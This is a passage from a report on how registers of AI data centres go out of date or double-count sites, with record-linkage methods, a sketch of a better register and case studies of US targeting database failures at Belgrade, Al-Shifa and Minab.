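The new tenant probably also changed what the chips do. xAI had presented Colossus as a machine for training its chatbot, Grok. Anthropic said it would mainly use the capacity to raise usage limits for its customers, which means serving models rather than training them. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* suggests that the site's mixture of chip types made it poorly suited to training Grok. None of this was visible in a satellite image from 15 June 2026, in which Epoch AI found no major changes since February, only some new solar panels.

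Data Center Map, a commercial directory, has recorded part of the change. Its entry *xAI Colossus 1* logs the lease on 7 May 2026 and lists Anthropic as a tenant, but it still gives the operator as xAI Corp and describes the site as a key part of xAI's work on Grok. The entry also gives the number of chips as 100,000 in one paragraph and more than 200,000 in the next, probably because the paragraphs date from different times. Neither paragraph is dated, so a reader can't tell which is newer.

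The entry for Anthropic could also go out of date quickly. SpaceX's filing for its share offering, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes agreements with Anthropic that run until May 2029 and cover Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Either company can end them with 90 days' notice. A monitor that checked the tenant once a year could learn of a departure nine months late.

#### Names and addresses in the permits

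A search for "SpaceXAI" would miss most older local documents. The Tri-State Defender reported that the county health department issued the air permit for the site's gas turbines to xAI Operations LLC. The legal group Earthjustice gives the data centre's address as 3231 Paul R. Lowry Road, while Data Center Map gives 3231 Riverport Rd. The house numbers match, so the street appears to have two names.

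The plant that will recycle wastewater beside the data centre has the same problem. In May 2025, a notice from the Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation (2025) gave the plant's address as Paul R Lowry Road and the applicant as CTC Properties LLC. A month later, the department's *Fact Sheet on Water Quality State Operating Permit SOP-24025* (2025) gave the address as 3644 Riverport Rd and the applicant as CTC Property LLC. Both documents carry the permit number SOP-24025, so a monitor can be confident that they describe the same plant.

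### The Abilene expansion

At Abilene, the intended user of some of the land changed before it had a building. Developers first planned to mine cryptocurrency there, according to *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026). They later built an AI campus for Oracle and OpenAI, and in November 2025 workers began clearing land for two more buildings.

On 7 March 2026, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that the two companies had dropped the expansion and that Meta was considering a lease. On 27 March, Crusoe announced that the buildings would serve Microsoft. In less than three weeks, the likely user went from OpenAI to perhaps Meta and then to Microsoft, while the site was little more than cleared ground.

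Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that the two buildings will hold 1,481,000 H100e by the end of 2027, compared with 1,019,000 in the eight original buildings. A database that still listed the expansion as OpenAI's would show more than twice OpenAI's actual expected capacity in Abilene. Adding Microsoft's campus as a new site would then count the same chips twice.

An outdated record can also look correct by coincidence. Under an early plan, Oracle was to lease the original site and sublet it to Microsoft, which would provide it to OpenAI, according to Construction Owners. That arrangement appears to have ended when OpenAI announced Stargate in January 2025. A database that still listed Microsoft as a tenant at Abilene would look current, but the entry would refer to the wrong buildings.

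### How databases count the same place

Three databases divide the ten buildings at Abilene, finished and planned, in different ways.

| Database | Entries | What they cover | Address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2 | The original campus; Microsoft's campus | 5502 Spinks Rd (original campus) |
| Data Center Map | 10 | The original campus; each of its eight buildings; Microsoft's campus | 5502 Spinks Rd |
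| Baxtel | 11 | Ten numbered buildings; Lancium's site | 351 Lancium Way |

All three are reasonable for some purpose. A company looking for space to rent may want an entry for each building, while a researcher comparing AI companies may want one for each campus. But adding up the entries can give the wrong total. Data Center Map's *Abilene Data Centers* describes each of the eight original buildings as part of a plan for a 200 MW data centre. That figure fits the first two buildings together, since Crusoe gives them 100 MW each. A program that read 200 MW from every building's entry would get 1,600 MW, or more if it also counted the entry for the whole campus, while Crusoe gives the campus 1,200 MW.

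Data Center Map's *Crusoe Abilene Microsoft Campus* lists the Microsoft campus at the same street address as the original campus, so the address cannot distinguish the two. Baxtel's *Crusoe* page lists a different address for the original campus, which also appears in public records as the Abilene Clean Campus, Stargate Site 1 and Project Radiance.

Two places can also share a name. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* lists a second Stargate data centre in "Abilene, Texas", also with chips owned by Oracle and used by OpenAI. The site is 20 km from the first, and its developer, Vantage, calls it Frontier. A monitor that matched entries by project, city, chip owner and user would treat the two sites as one, though together they will have more than 2 gigawatts of IT power.

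#### Colossus in the wrong place

Another directory, DC Hub, has at least three entries for the first Colossus data centre. *xAI Colossus 1* gives coordinates in Memphis but no street address. *xAI Colossus* gives coordinates about 14 km to the south-west, on "Paul R Lowery Road", a misspelling of the street where the building stands. An inspector who followed the first entry's coordinates would go to the wrong part of Memphis. Those coordinates are probably for the city as a whole, used because nobody had entered an address.

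The third entry, also called *xAI Colossus*, has the same coordinates as the second but lists the site under the Chattanooga data-centre market, more than 400 km away. DC Hub counts seven xAI facilities in Memphis, which may include some of these duplicates.

#### Upgrades that become new entries

Double counting can also happen when someone copies entries from a careful database without checking how they are related. Each entry in an older Epoch AI dataset of AI computing clusters describes a cluster at one point in time. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* explains that an upgrade gets its own entry if it raises performance by more than 20% or replaces most of the chips. The fields "Builds Upon" and "Superseded by" link the old and new entries. Epoch AI also marks an entry as a possible duplicate if it thinks the chance of duplication is above 20%.

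*Power & grid demand*, a website about data centres and electricity, has copied some of these entries into a table without the linking fields. The table lists Phase 2 of Colossus with 200,000 H100e and Phase 3 with 275,796. The Phase 3 figure includes the chips from Phase 2, so adding the rows gives 475,796 H100e, 73% more than the site had after the upgrade.

### What counts as one site

Some disagreements come from definitions rather than mistakes. Because Epoch AI groups nearby buildings by a shared chip owner or operator, a sale can change its count of data centres even if nobody builds anything.

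Epoch AI lists the ten buildings planned at Abilene as two data centres, with 824 and 672 MW of planned IT power, because Microsoft took over the expansion. If Oracle had kept the expansion and owned the chips in it, the same buildings would have been one data centre with 1,496 MW.

Crusoe operates the original buildings and is developing Microsoft's. If it also operates Microsoft's, the two campuses will share an operator, and Epoch AI's definition would allow a single entry. Epoch AI seems to have given more weight to the chip owner, which is sensible for a database about who controls AI compute. An inspectorate concerned with access to the buildings might treat the two campuses as one facility.

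Distance also affects whether sites are counted as one facility. Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 have the same chip owner, but Data Center Map puts them about 13 km apart, beyond Epoch AI's 10 km rule of thumb. Epoch AI lists them separately, with 340 MW and 946 MW of IT power, while Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* describes Colossus as a single facility with three buildings on both sides of the Tennessee–Mississippi border. Counted as one, they would have 1,286 MW and replace New Carlisle (1,037 MW) as the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's database.

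The registry by Richardson and colleagues has 775 entries, but each is a "project", which can include several facilities. Anyone comparing the registry with Epoch AI's database would first have to split up some of the entries.

How a law or treaty defines a site could decide who has to report. Suppose a country requires a declaration for any site above 10 MW and defines a site by who owns the chips. A company with a 16 MW data centre could sell half of its chips to a partner, and the building would then count as two 8 MW sites that neither company had to declare. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement is less open to this because its test is whether chips are in the same place or connected, rather than who owns them.

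### Corrections that look like changes

A record can also change when the site has not. Epoch AI's log of changes to its database, *AI data centers updates*, separates construction progress from revisions to earlier estimates. On 1 November 2026, it listed new construction at Huawei's data centre in Wuhu, China, which raised the site's estimated capacity to 97,000 H100e. Five days later, Epoch AI cut the figure to 53,000 because it had changed its view of which chips were inside. The power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW.

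Someone who compared only the capacity figures from the two dates might conclude that Huawei had removed nearly half of its compute in a week. That would be a false lead for a monitor looking for secret chip transfers.

Ownership entries have the same problem. On 30 October, Epoch AI changed the chip owner at a site in Ulanqab, China, from the data-centre company VNET to "ByteDance (speculative)". The change appears in the log as a revision, with no date for a sale, so ByteDance may have owned the chips from the beginning.

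Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 1 showed a similar dip, falling from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e in September 2025, when xAI was replacing air-cooled chillers with cooling towers and a new substation did not yet appear to be connected. The estimate was back at 276,000 by November, and the chips may have stayed in the building throughout.

A good record therefore needs to show both when a fact was true and when the record keeper learned or revised it. If a company bought a site in May and the monitor found out in October, recording only the October date would make it look as if the company had no responsibility for what happened there over the summer.

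### Matching entries across databases

Anyone who combines two databases has to decide which entries describe the same site. Statisticians call this record linkage. The classic method, which the Canadian statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969, compares two entries one field at a time. Each field needs two probabilities:

- *m* is the chance that the field agrees if both entries describe the same site
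- *u* is the chance that it agrees if they describe different sites.

The field then adds or subtracts a weight:

Weight if the field agrees = log₂(*m* ÷ *u*)

Weight if it disagrees = log₂((1 − *m*) ÷ (1 − *u*))

Each point of weight doubles the odds that the entries match. The values below are illustrative. For coordinates, "agree" could mean that the two points are within a kilometre of each other.

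| Field | *m* | *u* | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 0.95 | 0.001 | +9.9 | −4.3 |
| Name | 0.6 | 0.01 | +5.9 | −1.3 |

The value of *m* for names is low because one site often has several names, so a different name is only weak evidence that two entries describe different places. Adding the weights gives four possible totals.

| Coordinates | Name | Total weight | Likely explanation |
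|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | +15.8 | An unchanged site |
| Agree | Disagree | +8.6 | A renamed site |
| Disagree | Agree | +1.6 | A move, an error, or two sites with one name |
| Disagree | Disagree | −5.6 | Two unrelated sites |

A renamed site still matches strongly. Its total of +8.6 means this pattern is about 380 times as likely if the entries describe the same site as if they describe different sites. For a known name at new coordinates, the pattern is only 3 times as likely.

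The chance that two entries match depends on the odds before the comparison as well as on these weights. Suppose two databases each list the same 100 sites. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs of entries are true matches, so the odds against a randomly chosen pair matching are 99 to 1. A weight of +8.6 would raise the chance of a match to about 80%, and +1.6 would raise it to about 3%. If the monitor already thought the chance was 50%, perhaps because an owner had admitted entering the wrong coordinates, a weight of +1.6 would raise it to 75%.

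Fellegi and Sunter's method sets two cut-offs for the match score. A program links pairs of records that score above the upper one and rejects pairs below the lower one, and a person examines the rest. A known name at new coordinates should usually go to a person, because the program can give the same score to two records of one building and to records of two different campuses. DC Hub gives two locations for Colossus, but both entries refer to the same building, and their names match if the program ignores the "1" in one of them. The Stargate sites at Abilene and Shackelford are different campuses, but their names also match if both entries are called "Stargate Abilene".

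#### Where the weights mislead

The value of *u* for coordinates is far too low inside a large campus. Baxtel lists 13 other entries within a mile of the first Crusoe building at Abilene, so agreement to within a kilometre or two is almost no evidence that two of those entries describe the same building. The original campus and Microsoft's campus have different names and the same address, so a program using the values above would give the pair a weight of +8.6 and might wrongly merge them.

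Adding the weights also assumes that the fields vary independently once we know whether the entries match. A sale can change the name, the owner and the use on the same day, and the program would count that one event as three separate pieces of evidence against a match. A monitor could reduce this error by giving little weight to owner and use, or by comparing each new entry with a site's former names and owners as well as its current ones.

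Matching entries in two databases may not be independent evidence. Epoch AI finds some of its sites through other databases, and other trackers copy from Epoch AI. Two entries may agree on every field, including any mistakes, because one came from the other.

### A sounder record

Most of these errors are easier to avoid if the record keeps old information and shows when it applied. Part of such a record for Colossus 1, with an invented identifier, might look like this.

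| Part of the record | Entry | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | DC-1180 | Permanent | The register |
| Outline | Building, substations and cooling equipment | As seen on 15 June 2026 | Satellite image |
| Use of the building | Appliance factory | Until 2022 | CommercialSearch |
| | AI data centre | Conversion began in April 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Chip owner | xAI, listed by Epoch AI as SpaceXAI | Part of SpaceX since February 2026 | Epoch AI; Earthjustice |
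| Compute user | Anthropic | From about 1 June 2026 | Epoch AI's assumption |
| Next check of the user | Ask both companies | Every 90 days | Notice period in their agreements |

A permanent identifier keeps a facility's history linked to it when its name changes. A site boundary drawn on a map is more useful than a single point. At Abilene, it would show that the two campuses are separate neighbours even though they share an address, and whether new construction was inside the declared site.

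The register would need rules for sites that split or merge. If a site splits, each part could get a new identifier and a link to the original entry, which the monitor would close but not delete. Only open entries would count towards totals. If two sites merge, the combined entry could link back to both in the same way. If chips move between sites, both sites would keep their identifiers, and the monitor would record the date of departure under one and the date of arrival under the other.

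Parts of this already exist. Epoch AI's database has 576 dated entries on construction and capacity for its 96 sites, an average of six per site. Another 248 entries cover chips and include fields for the owner and user on a given date, though only 218 list an owner and 161 list a user. Each chip entry also shows whether the chip type came from a company or is an estimate.

The tracker computecompute.org goes further on identifiers and sources. According to UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources*, it links every record to its source and uses identifiers from the US Environmental Protection Agency's register of facilities. In some counties it also uses official records of each plot of land and its owner. It doesn't use commercial directories, so it shouldn't directly pick up DC Hub's mistakes about Colossus. But it takes its basic list of large sites from Epoch AI and could inherit that group's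 errors.

#### What it would cost

Most of the cost would come from rechecking. If a monitor checked a register of 1,000 sites every three months, and each check took a day's work and a $3,000 satellite image, the checks would require 4,000 working days a year, or about 18 full-time staff, and $12 million a year for images. That is small compared with the $38 billion cost of a single gigawatt of IT power. The monitor could save most of the image budget by checking finished buildings once a year and only their tenants every quarter.

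Information about tenants is harder to get, because companies must either volunteer it or be legally required to disclose it. A register that combined precise outlines with current users would also be valuable to spies, thieves and military planners. Its keepers would have to restrict access to some entries, so fewer outsiders could spot mistakes.

#### Errors that would remain

A better record would still omit sites that nobody has found, and it could still contain false claims from owners. If Harrow Lane's owner named a false tenant, the register would have a dated, sourced entry that was wrong. But the monitor could see from the entry that the claim came only from the owner, and could look for other evidence.

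Changes between checks would also go unnoticed until the next check. With a check every 90 days, a change at a random time would go unnoticed for 45 days on average, and an owner who knew the schedule could move chips out the day after a check. Movement notices and remote location checks would help more with this than a better database.

A recheck date is also useless if nothing happens when it passes. The register could automatically change an overdue entry from "confirmed" to "unconfirmed" and warn everyone who had copied it. But many copies would have no way to receive the warning, and their users would keep seeing the old entry with no sign that it was overdue.

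## How do military intelligence services keep track of sites, and how have they failed?

Military intelligence services have kept registers of other countries' sites for decades, usually without the owners' cooperation. The United States has disclosed more than most countries about its system, partly because it has had to explain mistakes. Three of its strikes went wrong because of errors about the kinds of facts that a monitor of data centres also has to establish: the location of a building in Belgrade, the ownership of a factory in Sudan and the purpose of a building in Iran.

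### How the United States records a site

The Basic Encyclopedia is the US military's catalogue of installations and areas that it might want to attack. Each installation has a Basic Encyclopedia (BE) number. According to the US Air Force's 1998 guide to targeting, the first four digits identify the aeronautical chart that covers the place, and the rest are a serial number. A suffix can distinguish separate facilities inside one installation. Analysts also give each entry a five-digit code for its function, so they can search for every oil refinery in a country without knowing their names.

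A BE number belongs to a place, so it stays the same when the site's name or owner changes. When an organisation moves, the number stays with the old site, and someone has to create or correct an entry for the new address.

The central store for these entries has long been the Modernized Integrated Database, a 1990s system run by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Since the late 2010s the DIA has been building a replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), which should take in new information faster. Someone must still keep each entry up to date. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) describes a target database with thousands of locations, in which each BE number is assigned to an agency responsible for updating it.

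The military also keeps no-strike lists of places that the law of war protects, such as hospitals, schools, embassies and places of worship. Each regional command maintains one for its area. A building's absence from the list does not make it a lawful target, but planners who check the list will get no warning about it. A complete list would have to include every school and clinic in a country, which is a much bigger job than cataloguing its bases.

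Before a planned strike, a target normally goes through roughly these steps:

1. Analysts propose the site and assemble a folder of evidence about it.
2. Intelligence staff "vet" the target by checking the evidence for what it is and where it is.
3. Planners and lawyers "validate" it by checking that an attack would serve the commander's aims and obey the law of war.
4. Staff compare the location with the no-strike list and estimate the harm to civilians nearby.
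5. A commander approves the strike. This is usually a three-star officer, or someone more senior if the target is sensitive, according to The Washington Post.

The last three steps depend on the second, vetting. If vetting puts the wrong building in the folder, lawyers and commanders will judge the military value of one place and the missiles will hit another.

### Belgrade, 1999

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on a building in New Belgrade. The bombs landed where the crew had aimed them, but the building was the Chinese embassy. The attack killed three Chinese journalists and injured 20 embassy staff, according to *Oral Presentation by Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering on June 17* (Pickering, 1999), the explanation the United States gave the Chinese government the next month.

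#### From a street address to coordinates

The intended target was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency that bought arms. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but bombs need coordinates. None of the three maps that the agency consulted showed the headquarters. Pickering describes how an intelligence officer in Washington tried to work out its position:

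1. The officer took a 1997 US government map that showed the street grid of New Belgrade.
2. On it, the officer marked two hotels and a political party's headquarters, whose addresses were known. All three were about a mile (1.6 km) east of Bulevar Umetnosti.
3. The officer drew parallel lines from those buildings to Bulevar Umetnosti.
4. The officer assumed that house numbers ran the same way along parallel streets, and read off where number 2 should be.

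Soldiers learn this kind of method to find an approximate position in the field. It works on street addresses only if parallel streets share a numbering system, with odd and even numbers on the same sides. Some of those conditions did not hold in New Belgrade, and the method gave a location about 300 metres from the real headquarters.

An error of 300 metres would matter less at an oil refinery, which analysts can recognise in a picture, than at a city office building, which looks much like its neighbours. The target folder gave the location but not the method used to find it. In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, Hamre (1999), the deputy secretary of defense, told Congress that senior officers would have questioned the location if the folder had described the method.

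#### Why the checks found nothing

The embassy had moved in 1996. According to CIA director George Tenet's testimony to Congress, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), every database that listed the embassy still had it at its old address, about four miles (over 6 km) away. The no-strike check therefore found no embassy near the target.

The new address was in the telephone book, and American officials had visited the building. A 1997 intelligence report even gave the correct address, but the report was about something else and nobody copied the address into a database. Tenet said embassies got little attention because the databases existed to catalogue targets. But the same databases also supplied the list of places to avoid.

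The review of the target's location was circular. An analyst at the government's mapping agency had entered the CIA's mistaken coordinates into a database. Staff at the US military's European Command then compared the coordinates on the target sheet with that database entry. The two sets matched because both came from the same mistake. The target and no-strike databases also shared information, so one outdated entry for the embassy had spread to several lists.

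As a hypothetical example, if three independent checks each caught 80% of errors, fewer than 1 error in 100 would get past all three. If all three relied on the same database entry, they would miss the same errors, and 1 in 5 would get through.

Human review did not correct for the databases' faults. The CIA reviewed the proposed target at three meetings but never discussed how the officer had found the building. Reviewers elsewhere assumed the location was accurate because the folder contained no warning about it. Satellite images didn't help, since they showed an office building with no visible flag or seal.

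#### The warning that arrived too late

One intelligence officer doubted the target. He had come across it by chance and remembered seeing, some years earlier, that the procurement headquarters was a block away. He tried to sort out the discrepancy, though this was outside his normal duties.

On Tuesday 4 May, he telephoned an officer in Naples who was responsible for the target and told him about the discrepancy. That evening he found information that tended to support his view. He did not manage to pass it on before leaving for a training course on 6 and 7 May, and he did not yet know that the building was on the bombing list. He learned this when he returned to his office on Friday afternoon, with the strike due that night. He could not reach his original contact, and by the time he spoke to another officer in Naples, the bomber was on its way.

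The two sides remembered that last call differently. The officers in Europe said they understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the same agency. No one who could have stopped the strike heard about the problem in time. The system had no way for someone outside the approval chain to mark a target as disputed, so the warning depended on telephone calls between people who hardly knew each other.

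#### China's response

China's foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, told Pickering that the American explanation was unconvincing and that China could not accept that the bombing was a mistake. In October 1999 two newspapers, The Observer in Britain and Politiken in Denmark, cited unnamed NATO sources who said the embassy was bombed deliberately because it was relaying Yugoslav military signals. American and British officials denied the claim.

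Pickering argued that the United States had no motive, since it needed China's help at the United Nations to end the war. He also pointed out that the errors had arisen separately, some as early as 1997. The American account is detailed and contains several embarrassing admissions, which makes it more believable. But the United States was investigating itself, and China could not examine the original files. The target was also the first that the CIA had proposed and assembled entirely by itself. The agency's inexperience could explain the mistake, but people who already doubted the American account found the exception suspicious.

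#### What changed afterwards

Tenet promised to speed up critical database updates and give higher priority to keeping records current. American officials abroad would have to report whenever a foreign embassy moved or opened, and in future wars the United States would ask other governments where their buildings were. In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. The United States paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families, and later $28 million for the damage to the building.

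Hamre suggested that target folders describe how analysts had located each building, with stricter standards for offices in cities than for large, distinctive sites. He thought the no-strike system was sound in principle but inadequate in practice, because it relied on poorly maintained databases.

In the CIA testimony, Tenet explained that database maintenance had suffered because the work is "low visibility, unrewarding, and unappreciated", and is often the first activity cut when resources are tight. New reporting rules for embassies would not remove the pressure to cut this work, and they did not improve tracking of the far larger number of schools and clinics.

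### Al-Shifa, 1998

On 20 August 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, the United States fired cruise missiles at the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The missiles hit the intended building, killing a night watchman and destroying a plant that made a large share of the country's medicines. American officials said the factory was linked to a chemical used in making the nerve agent VX, and that al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, had a financial interest in it.

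#### An owner they had not identified

Salah Idris, a Sudanese-born Saudi businessman, had bought the factory about five months before the strike. American officials acknowledged afterwards that they had not known he owned it. They had based their claim about bin Laden on his reported investments in Sudan's state arms industry, which they believed had ties to the factory, and not on evidence about Idris.

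After officials learned about Idris, they suggested that he too had links to terrorists, and the US Treasury froze about $24 million of his money. He sued in early 1999, and that May the government released the money instead of defending the freeze in court. The release suggests that the government doubted it could defend its case in public, though it doesn't prove that Idris had no such links.

Knowing about the sale might not have prevented the attack, because officials also had evidence about the chemical. But they would have realized that their information on the factory's finances was at least five months old, and they could have asked whether the alleged connection to bin Laden continued under the new owner.

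#### The soil sample

The main physical evidence was soil that an agent working for the CIA had collected near the factory. A laboratory found that the soil contained EMPTA, a chemical used in one method of making VX. American officials argued that EMPTA had no commercial use and could not have been there by accident.

Critics raised several objections:

- The public evidence rested on one sample from one spot, and the agent had reportedly collected it outside the factory walls.
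- EMPTA had possible legitimate uses, at least in research, and some chemists thought a laboratory might confuse it with a similar compound from a pesticide.
- Even if the result was correct, EMPTA in the soil would not show that the factory had made it. Someone could have stored, transported or spilled it there.

Idris's lawyers commissioned their own tests. Thomas Tullius, a chemist at Boston University, supervised the analysis of samples from the grounds and a septic tank, and found neither EMPTA nor its breakdown product. These results make continuous production at the factory less likely, but they cannot prove that the CIA's sample was wrong, because Idris paid for the work and his team collected the samples after the attack.

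Michael Barletta, an American specialist in weapons proliferation, reviewed the public evidence in late 1998 and concluded that the factory had probably played no part in developing chemical weapons. In 2004, the 9/11 Commission reported that President Clinton and his senior advisers still defended the decision, citing the soil sample, but that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

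People who knew the factory could have helped. Tom Carnaffin, a British engineer who had worked there during its construction, told reporters that he had seen no sign of weapons work. The United Nations had also approved a contract for the factory to supply veterinary medicine to Iraq, so its ordinary business was documented.

The government published no inquiry like the one after Belgrade and announced no change in how it checks who owns a target. Idris never received compensation. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed his company's case, ruling that the decision to attack was a political matter that courts could not review.

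### Minab, 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building had once been part of a neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) Navy. Officials who described a Pentagon inquiry to reporters said the missiles were American Tomahawks.

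The Pentagon has not released that inquiry, so most public information about the causes comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may want to shift blame to another agency. The building's history is better established because several newsrooms examined satellite images that others can check.

#### What the images showed

The New York Times (2026) and The Washington Post each studied the images. Bloomberg's investigation, which The Free Press Journal summarises, gives a third set of dates.

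| Date | Change at the site | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | A fence goes up between the building and the base | The New York Times |
| 2015 to early 2016 | A wall divides the two, and the building gets its own entrances | The Washington Post |
| 2017 | A play area is visible on Google Earth | The Washington Post |
| 2018 | Bright paint, a football field and assembly areas are visible | The Free Press Journal |
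| 2022 | New walls separate a nearby clinic from the buildings around it | The Washington Post |

The New York Times also found that the watchtowers near the building had been removed and its walls painted blue and pink. The dates in these accounts differ slightly, probably because each team had images from different days. In every account, the building looked like a school at least eight years before the strike.

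In a register, this would be a site that had split in two. The IRGC still used the base, so an analyst who checked only whether the IRGC was still there could have missed that one building was no longer part of the base.

#### What the military's record said

According to The New York Times, the DIA's "target coding" still labelled the school building as a military target when the agency passed the coding to US Central Command, which was running the war. Officers there used the outdated information to create the coordinates for the strike.

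Accounts differ about what kind of target the military thought it was. Bloomberg's sources described an entry for an IRGC facility. One person told The Washington Post the building was on the target list as a factory, and another said an arms depot in the same area was a target. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there, according to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. These accounts could all be partly true, since an old entry for a base might have made a report about a commander more believable. Without the inquiry, outsiders cannot tell which information mattered most.

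Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. If so, as in Belgrade, the missiles hit the building that planners had chosen rather than straying from a target on the base.

#### The analyst's note

An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and made a note of it. The note was in a digital tool not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Planners who opened the database entry would have had no sign that the note existed.

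Reports differ on how much the analyst understood, but either account would have justified another look. Bloomberg's sources said the analyst had noticed changes to the site. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* cites a US official who said the analyst had identified the building as a school, but that this discovery did not reach enough of the other agencies and staffs.

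Similarly, a 1997 report gave the Chinese embassy's correct address. In both cases the government had the right information years before the strike, but nobody added it to the record that planners used.

It is also unclear who should have updated the entry. A person familiar with the targeting process told The Washington Post that this was probably the job of either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. Many DIA analysts work inside Central Command, and the same person thought the amount of data might have overwhelmed them.

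#### Old images and ignored warnings

Targeting officials relied on satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school, according to New York Times reporting cited by Bloomberg. Images that old would date from about 2019, but images from 2018 already showed a football field. The planners' images may have been older than reported or too coarse, or the people who looked at them may have seen what they expected from the database.

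According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), summarising CNN's reporting, the Pentagon's platform for developing targets also had built-in alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency". If this reporting is right, the military had the kind of recheck date that a good register needs, but officers could still approve a target after that date had passed.

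#### A thousand targets in a day

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In 1999, the air campaign against Yugoslavia hit about 900 in 78 days, or fewer than 12 a day. Hamre said the embassy was the only one of those 900 targets that analysts had misidentified during target development. At that rate, a list of 1,000 targets would contain about one such error on average. The true rate in 1999 may have been higher, because investigators had not yet explained 14 other cases of unintended damage.

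Faster targeting leaves less time to find these errors, but it does not fully explain Minab. The United States had been planning for a war with Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. If ordering and examining a new image took two hours per target, 50 analysts could recheck 1,000 targets in about a week. Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon lawyer, similarly distinguished in comments to Bloomberg between targets that appear in an emergency and those that planners have chosen in advance.

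#### The Maven system

Planners used the Maven Smart System, which is made by the American company Palantir and combines more than 150 sources of data. During the preparations for war, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Washington Post. It worked with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Officials told The New York Times that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

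According to Bloomberg's sources, some staff at Central Command trusted Maven too much and expected it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. According to The Free Press Journal, people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is responsible for the quality of the data.

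Palantir's reply may be correct about its contract, but it does not address what users believed. Nobody was checking for old data if analysts thought the software was doing it and the company thought the analysts were.

Officials had told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike probably resulted from human error. Bloomberg's later reporting attributes a larger role to the software. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that none of this reporting shows an AI system deciding by itself to attack a school. The wrong label was years older than the war and could have caused the same strike with paper files. Maven probably carried the label through the process quickly and made it look as though it had been checked.

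#### Safeguards that had already shrunk

In late 2022, Congress ordered the creation of a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose work included updating the no-strike lists. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, said that work stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the centre's staff. He told the Associated Press that people at the Pentagon knew the list was out of date. Tenet had promised in 1999 to give such records a higher priority, but by 2026 that priority had either faded or never extended to schools.

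Staffing across the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm fell by about 90%, according to Bloomberg's sources, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site before the attack. The rules did not require such a review, but a reviewer might have asked for a recent image.

#### How many people died

Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm in conflicts, identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all aged 13 or under. The Associated Press gives the group's full range for the death toll as 157 to 168.

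Iranian figures have varied more. State media reported around 150 deaths the day after the strike and soon raised the figure to 168, according to the Associated Press. On 11 March, The Washington Post and The New York Times cited an Iranian figure of at least 175. In April the local prosecutor lowered the official total to 156, which included a six-month-old fetus. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen's July article for CNN, cited an Iranian state media figure of 168 children and 14 adults, or 182 in total. Someone probably mistook the earlier total of 168 for the number of children. The Airwars count is the best supported because it is based on names that the group compared across many sources.

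#### The unreleased inquiry

An officer from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted his findings in April, according to Cohen. Central Command then kept the report for further examination. By early July, the Pentagon had also not asked the DIA for the detailed review of intelligence that normally follows a major strike. A US official said the inquiry was meant to replace that review, while other sources said the two could have run at the same time.

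In mid-October, officials said they intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The elections have passed, and the report is apparently still unpublished. In late November, Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026) cited legal scholars who wrote that the United States had not acknowledged the strike. In July, President Trump said he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

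The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. In its view, the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. Anyone who looked at a recent image could have seen signs that the building was a school, so the mission's finding does not depend on every detail of the leaks being right.

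#### What has changed since

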